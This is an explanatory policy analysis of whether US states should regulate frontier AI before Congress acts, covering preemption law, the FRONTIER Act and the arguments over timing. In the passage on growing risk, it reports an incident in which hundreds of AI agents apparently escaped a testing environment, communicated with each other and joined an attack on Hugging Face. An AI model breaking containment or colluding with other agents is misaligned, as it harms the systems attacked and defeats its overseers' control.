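# Should a State Regulate Frontier AI Before the Federal Government Does? The Arguments on Timing and the Lessons of Social Media

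## The decision and the law behind it

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published description of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Congress has passed no frontier AI law. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws since late 2025 have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

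A legislator in one of the other forty-seven states therefore has to decide when to act as well as what to write. The state can pass a law now. It can defer to existing or expected federal rules. Or it can pass a law that takes effect in, say, two years, but only if Congress has not acted by then.

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. He objected to how the bill chose which models to cover and was not vetoing it to wait for federal action. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. California passed a different frontier law the next year.

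A clear example of a state deferring to the federal government has to come from outside AI. On November 20, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York vetoed a bill that would have banned three food additives and required companies to disclose the safety basis for others. Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State's Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026) lists four reasons from her veto message, two of which concern the federal government: oversight of food ingredients is traditionally a federal job, and the Food and Drug Administration had already banned one of the three additives, Red No. 3, effective January 2027. The other two remain legal under federal law and therefore in New York, while California's ban on them starts on January 1, 2027. Hochul deferred to an agency that had already used its power to ban additives, whereas a legislator who defers on frontier AI at the end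 of 2026 is relying on a statute that Congress has yet to write.

### What counts as frontier AI

Most frontier AI laws and bills set their threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to build a model. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to reach it, so only companies with enormous data centers come near it. Utah's HB 286, a bill that failed in 2026, used this threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, uses the same compute threshold.

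Compute is a useful proxy for a model's danger because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the finished model. But Newsom argued against SB 1047 that a smaller, specialized model could be as dangerous as a large one, or more so, and that a law based on size would not cover it.

State legislatures are also writing rules on chatbots that talk to children and on software that employers use to screen applicants. Those rules belong to a separate argument, mainly because they address different harms and place the duty on different parties. Frontier laws aim to prevent rare, very large harms. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a biological weapons attack, a power outage and a large-scale hack as examples. The duty falls on the company that trains the model, whoever uses it. New York's five-year ban on toys with built-in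 chatbots, which Hochul signed on November 24, 2026, instead targets a particular kind of product. According to FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*, it covers the toys' manufacture, distribution and sale, with a fine of $15,000 a day for each violation. The ban applies regardless of how much compute went into the chatbot.

The federal government also treats the two groups differently. According to ABC News, the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state protections for minors and state rules for the businesses and people who use AI systems. A state could therefore lose its power over frontier developers but keep its chatbot law. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, would divide the work similarly. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal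 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he thinks states should keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to bring back his own frontier bill in the coming session. The two areas overlap somewhat, since HB 286 would have required child protection plans from large developers whose chatbots had a million monthly users and could foreseeably reach minors.

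### How state and federal power divide

A state legislature does not need federal permission to regulate. States have a general power, called the police power, to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Congress can act only under powers listed in the Constitution, and the most important one here is its power over commerce among the states.

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), the Congressional Research Service's standard guide for Congress, distinguishes two kinds. In express preemption, the federal law specifies which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. They may find that federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones, as the Supreme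 Court has held for nuclear safety. They may also find a conflict, either because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Implied preemption can apply even when the federal law has an express clause, so a state law that falls outside the clause's wording can still be preempted.

Courts deciding preemption cases look for what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has sometimes started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power, but Adkins and colleagues show that it has done so inconsistently. Since a 2016 decision, lower courts have disagreed about whether the presumption applies to express preemption clauses. Much therefore depends on the exact wording of a federal statute, and a state legislator who acts first has to draft a bill without seeing that wording.

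The Constitution also limits state laws, even where Congress has not acted. On the same day as her food veto, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made every generative AI platform warn users that its output may be inaccurate. She wrote that such a broad rule could "present constitutional and pragmatic challenges". WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) explains that this was a concern about free speech. Opponents can also argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce.

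### Floor, ceiling and moratorium

Suppose State A requires frontier developers to report a serious safety incident within 3 days, and State B allows 30. With no federal law, a company that operates in both has to track two deadlines and perhaps two definitions of "incident". A patchwork is a set of differing state laws like these that one company must obey at the same time. President Trump used the word in November 2025 when he called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

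Now suppose that Congress sets a deadline of 15 days.

If the federal deadline is a floor, or minimum, it replaces State B's weaker 30-day rule but leaves State A's stricter 3-day rule in force. ChangeLab Solutions explains that the Clean Water Act works this way, letting states set pollution standards that are tougher than the federal one but not looser. Floor preemption removes only part of a patchwork, since the company still has to meet the 3-day deadline in State A.

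If the federal deadline is a ceiling, states may not add requirements on the same matter. Congress often sets a ceiling by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. Both state deadlines would then be invalid, even though a company could meet every deadline by reporting within 3 days. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules under a clause with this wording, although slaughterhouses could follow both sets of rules. State A might still be able to have a 15-day rule of its own. Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has read two such statutes as allowing state requirements that match the federal ones.

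A moratorium is a period in which states may not pass or enforce AI laws, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. If Congress suspended state AI laws for ten years and set no reporting deadline of its own, the 3-day and 30-day rules would no longer apply, and no law would require the company to report an incident during that time. If Congress paired the suspension with its own 15-day rule, the effect for those years would be close to that of a ceiling.

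Recent proposals in Congress differ on how much room to leave states to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A House draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, in effect making the federal requirements the maximum in those three areas. In November Representative Trahan released an outline that would change the clause to make them a minimum that states could exceed.

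Under the November version, State A's rule would probably survive, but that depends on who applies the test, because a 3-day deadline that produces thin, hurried reports is not obviously "more protective" than a 15-day one. Some federal statutes give this kind of judgment to an agency. The law on real-estate settlements, for example, lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decide whether a state law is inconsistent with the federal one, but the Bureau may not find a state law inconsistent if it protects consumers better.

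### Why an order, a statement or an accord is not a statute

Only valid federal law can displace state law (Better Balance, *An Introduction to Federal Preemption*, 2017). A bill becomes a federal statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the President signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto.

The executive order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it put some states' broadband money at risk. Farmer, in *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, points out that the order rests on the President's authority to direct federal agencies, unlike the moratorium that had failed in Congress. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* found that an earlier draft would not itself have invalidated any state AI law. After the signing, Gibson Dunn's *President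 Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to keep expecting states to legislate and enforce. A judge could still strike down a state law in a lawsuit prompted by the order, but only on the basis of the Constitution or existing federal law. A president can also easily revoke an earlier order, as Trump did in 2025 when, according to the law firm Pillsbury, he replaced President Biden's main AI order with his own.

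A regulation that an agency issues under authority from Congress can override state law as a statute can, but a policy statement only announces how the agency reads the law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The December order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* objects that Congress gave that agency power over communications providers, not AI companies. Both objections come from opponents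 of the policy. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, says only that the administration's likely theories "may face significant obstacles in court".

In a voluntary accord with the White House, AI companies promise to do certain things. Congress does not vote on the accord, and a company that breaks its promise does not break a law by doing so. State law applies to the signatories as it did before.

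### Chronology, September 2024 to December 2026

Broadband Breakfast is the source for entries that name no other.

- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American leadership in AI, the date given in Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy*.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate strips the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill, 99 to 1.
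- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan that, as Epstein Becker Green notes, discourages AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws.
- November 19, 2025: Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports a new Republican push in Congress.
- November 20, 2025: A draft executive order leaks, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).
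- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, directed at state AI laws.
- By the end of 2025: California and New York have passed frontier laws, ABC News reports.
- January 9, 2026: The Justice Department sets up its AI Litigation Task Force, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.
- February 12, 2026: The White House tells Utah's Senate majority leader that it opposes HB 286, which later dies.
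- March 20, 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- May 14, 2026: Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law based on notices.
- June 4, 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports the House draft from Obernolte and Trahan.
- July 1, 2026: The Federal Trade Commission votes 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed statement.
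- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- By October 22, 2026: Illinois has become the third state with a frontier law, as the American Enterprise Institute records.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: Trahan proposes to turn the FRONTIER Act's ceiling into a floor.
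- November 20, 2026: Hochul vetoes the accuracy-warning bill, WXXI News reports.
- December 1, 2026: Fiefia tells a Washington panel that he will bring his Utah bill back, according to Keith.

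## The case that states cannot wait

The argument for acting before Congress rests on four claims:

1. Congress will not pass a frontier AI law in time.
2. The risk from frontier AI grows in the meantime.
3. A state law can reduce that risk.
4. A state law does not stop Congress from passing a better one later.

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, a legislator who expects Congress to do nothing but thinks a state law would change nothing has no reason to hurry.

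### Who makes the argument

Governor Hochul made the case that states cannot wait when she signed the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, in December 2025, a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* quotes her as saying that New York was building on California's law "as the federal government lags behind". She does not think that states should always go first, since she deferred to federal regulators on food additives eleven months later. Her complaint about AI was that the federal government had produced no rule she could defer to.

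The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it since September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law. They wrote in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025) that "in the absence of federal leadership" New York and California could create a de facto national standard.

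Keith reports that Utah Republican Doug Fiefia told the December 1 panel in Washington that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. His position is a little awkward, because the catastrophic risks he would leave to the federal government are the main ones his own frontier bill addresses. The fairest reading is probably that he means the bill as a stopgap, which would make the two consistent.

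On October 5, 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council met to hear testimony on a package of AI bills, which the Council presented as an alternative to waiting for federal standards, according to Shore News Network. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the Council he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI systems on the current path. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked the companies' representatives how likely the worst case was. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as 20 percent. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". KSAT also reports that Anthropic's Logan Graham saw a role for state and local governments in developing rules.

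One of the Council's bills would forbid companies to sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. The penalty would be up to $25,000 per instance. Other bills would:

- protect employees and some contractors who report dangers to public health or safety;
- let people sue a company if they suffer harm from a foreseeable misuse that it failed to guard against;
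- pay a member of the public 25 percent of any money the city recovers because of that person's complaint;
- require disclosure of certain safety incidents, in some cases within 24 hours for city agencies.

The Council had passed none of these when it held the hearing. The package also covers much more than frontier risk, since the outside validation would examine privacy and unequal effects on different groups as well as safety. A $25,000 penalty is trivial for a company that spends billions on training, though losing the right to sell in New York City would matter.

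### What Congress has tried

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts three attempts in Congress to preempt state AI law. The Senate rejected the first, the ten-year moratorium, 99 to 1 in July 2025. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. The third was the House draft of June 2026.

The moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 included no federal safety rule, so senators were deciding whether to suspend state laws and put nothing in their place. A state legislator can reasonably conclude that Congress is unlikely to do that. The vote is much weaker evidence about whether Congress would pass its own frontier AI law, or whether it would agree to preempt state laws as part of the deal.

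Obernolte, Trahan and four other members released the June draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In return for the three years of preemption, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and pay for outside audits every six months. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the preemption unless Congress renewed them.

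Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft. Labor and consumer groups quickly opposed it, as did AI safety groups that liked much of it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

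The sponsors then split up the draft because a single bill might have had to pass through eight House committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties |
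|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
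| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Retain a federally licensed private assessor, with access to unredacted records |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed assessor judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

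The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on a new finding. Companies that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

One weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that a Commerce Department official could raise the 10^26 threshold for coverage by regulation but could not lower it. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover that model. Newsom's objection to regulating by size applies here too.

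Section 9(b) would take away most of a state's power to write rules for frontier AI. It would forbid a state or city to "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could keep their laws on minors and on users of AI, rules for their own agencies' purchases, and general laws that do not single out AI developers. They would also gain some power to enforce the federal rules, because their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

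A state should not count on the word "new" to protect a law it passes before the federal statute. A court could read the word as sparing such laws, which would reward states that hurried. But the ban covers enforcement as well as adoption, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the sponsors aimed the clause at. The governors of California and New York had signed theirs the year before.

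Section 9 of the July text would also bar state rules indefinitely, starting on the day of enactment. Fiefia complained on December 1 about a three-year preemption, but that limit was in the June draft. Developers' first federal frameworks and audits would not be due for at least a year. Until then, no state could enforce a requirement to publish a framework, and the federal requirement would not yet apply.

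In November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that Section 9 would set a floor instead of a ceiling. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. As of late November, she had not published the full text, so state legislators could not yet check how the bill would decide which of two laws is stricter.

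### Putting dates on a federal law

The November election made the House more likely to pass an AI law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate. Most voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had mattered a great deal in deciding whom to vote for. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Their party will now control the House schedule.

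Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. They would also need Trump's support, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax," and his White House wants only light federal rules. A federal floor that states can exceed makes the bill easier for Democrats to support, but it removes what industry and the White House most want from the bill, a bar on stricter state laws. The incoming majority also has not settled its own procedure, as some future committee chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

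At a panel on December 1, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect the president to sign one within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Three speakers are a small sample, and Fiefia has a bill to promote. Schruers's view is the most informative, because his members want a national standard and he still did not predict a comprehensive one.

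A legislator can turn this into a range of dates by listing what would have to happen for a federal law to be signed early, late or in between, and then adding the time until its first duties take effect. The dates below are rough estimates, based on the FRONTIER Act's one-year wait for safety frameworks.

| Path | What would have to happen | Law signed | Federal frameworks due |
|---|---|---|---|
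| Early | The sponsors settle preemption in the first months of 2027, at least four Republican senators join, and Trump signs | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Middle | The dispute over preemption lasts through 2027, and a deal passes at the end of the two-year Congress, perhaps inside a larger bill | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Late | That Congress ends in January 2029 without a law, and a new Congress and a new president start again | 2030 | 2031 |

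The panelists thought the early path was barely possible. Suppose a state passes a law in spring 2027 that takes effect in January 2028. On the late path, the law covers developers for at least three years before any federal framework is due. On the early path, its effect depends on the kind of preemption. If the federal law sets a floor, the state law covers developers for most of a year before the federal framework is due, and it may survive afterwards if it is stricter. If the federal law sets a ceiling that applies from enactment, it overrides the state law before that law takes effect.

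The range should move earlier if four Republican senators back the same text or a committee votes on it, and later if the White House threatens a veto.

### Two ways to misread Congress

Any member can introduce a bill, and the House routinely refers it to a committee, so a bill's introduction is not a sign of progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records both steps on July 23 and, as of early September, nothing after them. In June, Broadband Breakfast had called the House draft the Republicans' most viable vehicle for federal AI rules before the midterms, but no law passed in time. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven related bills had got through the House Science Committee by then, but none had reached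 the floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. By late November his co-author was rewriting the bill. It will expire unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, and a sponsor would then have to introduce it again.

Congress can move quickly when both parties want the same thing, so it would be the opposite mistake to treat past inaction as proof that it will never act. The record does look poor. In June, a selective tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. But Trump signed that law on May 19, 2025, less than five months after the Congress that passed it first met.

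The failed attempts are also poor evidence that Congress cannot act. When the defenders of state laws won the vote in July 2025, Congress did act, and it did what the states wanted. The moratorium and its successor were both part of larger bills, and a federal law could pass the same way, with little warning from committee hearings.

So the claim that Congress will not act in time holds up fairly well for 2027. It gets weaker with each year after that.

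### Whether the risk is growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours. By May it put a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), used a stricter version of the same measure and found that task length was doubling about every four months.

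At that pace, the figure would double six times during one two-year Congress, a 64-fold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but it lends some support to Fiefia's remark that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

METR's figure measures ability, and a more able model is more dangerous only if its developer's safeguards fail to keep up. An incident in July 2026 is more direct evidence about safeguards. In a statement for the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She did not name the company in that passage of the statement, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office released, but her description fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about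 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a security test and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The intrusion into one company's systems probably meets the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control of a model, though it fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also happened at a leading developer that had strong reasons to prevent it. Together with METR's trend, the incident supports the claim that the risk is rising, but it doesn't show how fast.

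Houchin used the incident to argue for a federal law. Evidence that frontier AI is dangerous strengthens the case for regulation at any level of government, and it favors state action only while Congress does nothing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said in September that development should slow, and Congress would have more time if the companies slowed down on their own. But KSAT reports that a coordinated slowdown faces several obstacles, and the accord the companies signed with Trump that month is voluntary.

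### What one state can do about a worldwide risk

Opponents can reply that a state is too small to regulate AI effectively. A model trained in one state can cause harm in any other, and a developer in China has little reason to follow a Utah law. KSAT similarly says that Hochul and other governors have limited power because AI crosses state and national borders.

Gounardes and Bores answer this with their point about a de facto national standard. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, and once it has published a safety framework to satisfy New York, people in other states can read it too. The precautions in the framework also extend to other states, because a company cannot easily secure a model against theft for New Yorkers alone. Axios likewise described New York and California as setting the de facto rules for frontier companies. Industry lobbyists contributed to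 this by persuading New York to bring its bill closer to California's, so that companies would face similar demands in both states.

That answer is stronger for the first large state to act than for the fifth. If California already makes a company publish a framework, an identical law in Utah would produce the same document. Utah's law would still give its officials the power to enforce the requirement themselves, and it would be a backup if a court struck down California's. But to reduce risk further, a later state has to require something the earlier ones do not. Fiefia says Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. A small state that demands much more than the others risks driving companies out. Schruers warned on December 1 that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too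 difficult, and a frontier developer that left Utah would go on training the same model.

State regulation does not reach developers abroad that do no business in the state. The claim that a state can reduce the risk is therefore true of the risk from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Whether a state law gets in Congress's way

A state statute cannot legally block a federal one. State laws may even help, because they give Congress something to copy. Hendrix reports that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the June draft's main duties drew on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It is harder to tell whether state laws make a federal law more likely, but the history of other technologies provides some evidence.

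A state that acts early because Congress is slow could delay Congress further, which complicates the case for early action. Preemption has been the main controversy over the federal bill since June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, partly because states already have laws that it could override. Each new state law gives another governor and congressional delegation something to defend, and gives companies another reason to insist on a federal ceiling. Trahan's floor would remove most of that conflict, but her co-author has not accepted it.

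## The case for deferring to federal rules

Five independent arguments support leaving the regulation of frontier developers to the federal government. For example, a legislator may doubt that differing state laws cost developers much and still think that only federal agencies can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Most of the arguments came up in California's 2024 debate over SB 1047.

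### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required safeguards and imposed a form of liability on developers of large models (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's frontier AI bill. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had already written to Wiener that the science of testing models was too immature to put into state law. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology was still working out the methods. She also thought the bill focused on hypothetical extreme harms and neglected harms that AI was already causing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener the same month, arguing that the federal government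 should handle the national security aspects of frontier AI, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

Wiener answered that Kwon had not criticized a single provision, and that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it covered anyone doing business in the state. He responded to the concern about small firms by saying that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million to train a model or $10 million to fine-tune one (adapt an existing model with further training). West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener would have supported a federal law but thought Congress was too slow on technology to wait for. The industry was also divided. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs,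 though it found some parts "concerning or ambiguous".

Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but he accepted little of their argument for leaving the matter to Washington. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no role for the state in AI's national security implications. He cited guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing as an example of evidence-based work, but did not say that California should wait for it. He objected instead that the bill put strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model and was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI systems were heading.

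The blogger thezvi disputed that complaint in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replying that the bill mainly required a company spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Such a duty can keep pace with the technology fairly well, because the developer writes the plan and can update it.

Newsom then commissioned a group of academics, including the AI scholar Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks, and signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he took an 85-page plan to Washington in November 2026 and offered it as "a template" for federal regulation. His veto is therefore a good precedent for taking another year to get a bill right, but not for leaving the matter to Congress.

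### One state's rule binds the whole country

Gounardes and Bores, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, welcomed the prospect of New York and California setting a standard for the whole country. Free-market groups objected to that prospect in a January 2026 letter to Congress, warning that a few states could end up setting "de facto national standards" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*).

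The best evidence that one state's AI law can affect people in other states is that supporters of state laws agree it can. Opponents object to one state making decisions for the others. A hospital in Ohio may depend on a model that its developer changed to comply with California law, but Ohioans can't vote for or against California's legislators.

This argument is weak against disclosure laws and fairly strong against laws that control whether or when a company can release a model. If California makes a company publish its safety framework, Ohioans get more information and lose nothing. But Ohioans also have to wait if California makes the company hold a model back until an outside body approves it.

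Ohio also has no say when a state declines to regulate, because until Congress acts, the developer's managers decide what precautions to take for Ohio and California alike. The coalition asked Congress for a limited period of preemption "while a durable national framework is developed", which would bar state rules before federal ones existed. Ohio's representatives in Congress could vote on that arrangement, but Ohioans would have no more protection than before.

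### What a patchwork costs

Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December 1 panel in Washington that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. If a company has to pay a lawyer $20,000 to work out what each state's law requires, ten such laws cost it $200,000. A large company would hardly notice that expense, but a ten-person company might otherwise spend the money on another employee.

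Rules can also conflict directly. Keith reports Schruers's example of online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. States could also define AI products differently, so a company might not know whether a given law covers it.

The most prominent estimate of the total cost comes from Schruers's own association, CCIA. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. S&P Global (2025) repeated the figure in a report on the campaign for a moratorium, which Trump, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported.

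Wagener had published a lower estimate of up to $269 billion six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). Both totals have two parts:

| Part | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper federal contracts | AI makes workers 25% more productive; preemption raises adoption by 20%; so contractors save 5% of $1.3 trillion, or $65 billion | AI makes workers 15% more productive; preemption raises adoption by 20%; so contractors save 3% of $1.3 trillion, or $39 billion |
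| More tax revenue | AI adds about $120 billion a year to GDP; the government collects 17% of ten years' gains, or $204 billion | AI adds a growing amount to GDP, reaching 1.5% by 2035; the government collects 17.3% of the gains, or $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The contracts figure depends on the 20 percent rise in adoption, for which Wagener gives no source. He also assumes that competition would make contractors pass all their savings on to the government.

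The larger problem is in the tax revenue, which makes up over 90 percent of the November total. Wagener took the 1.5 percent from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Knowledge at Wharton describes it as the group's projection of what AI as a whole will add to the economy by 2035, but Wagener credited all of it to preemption. His calculation in effect assumes that state laws would cancel every gain from AI. He argues that fragmented rules would slow adoption "to a crawl", but he offers no measurement of any such slowdown.

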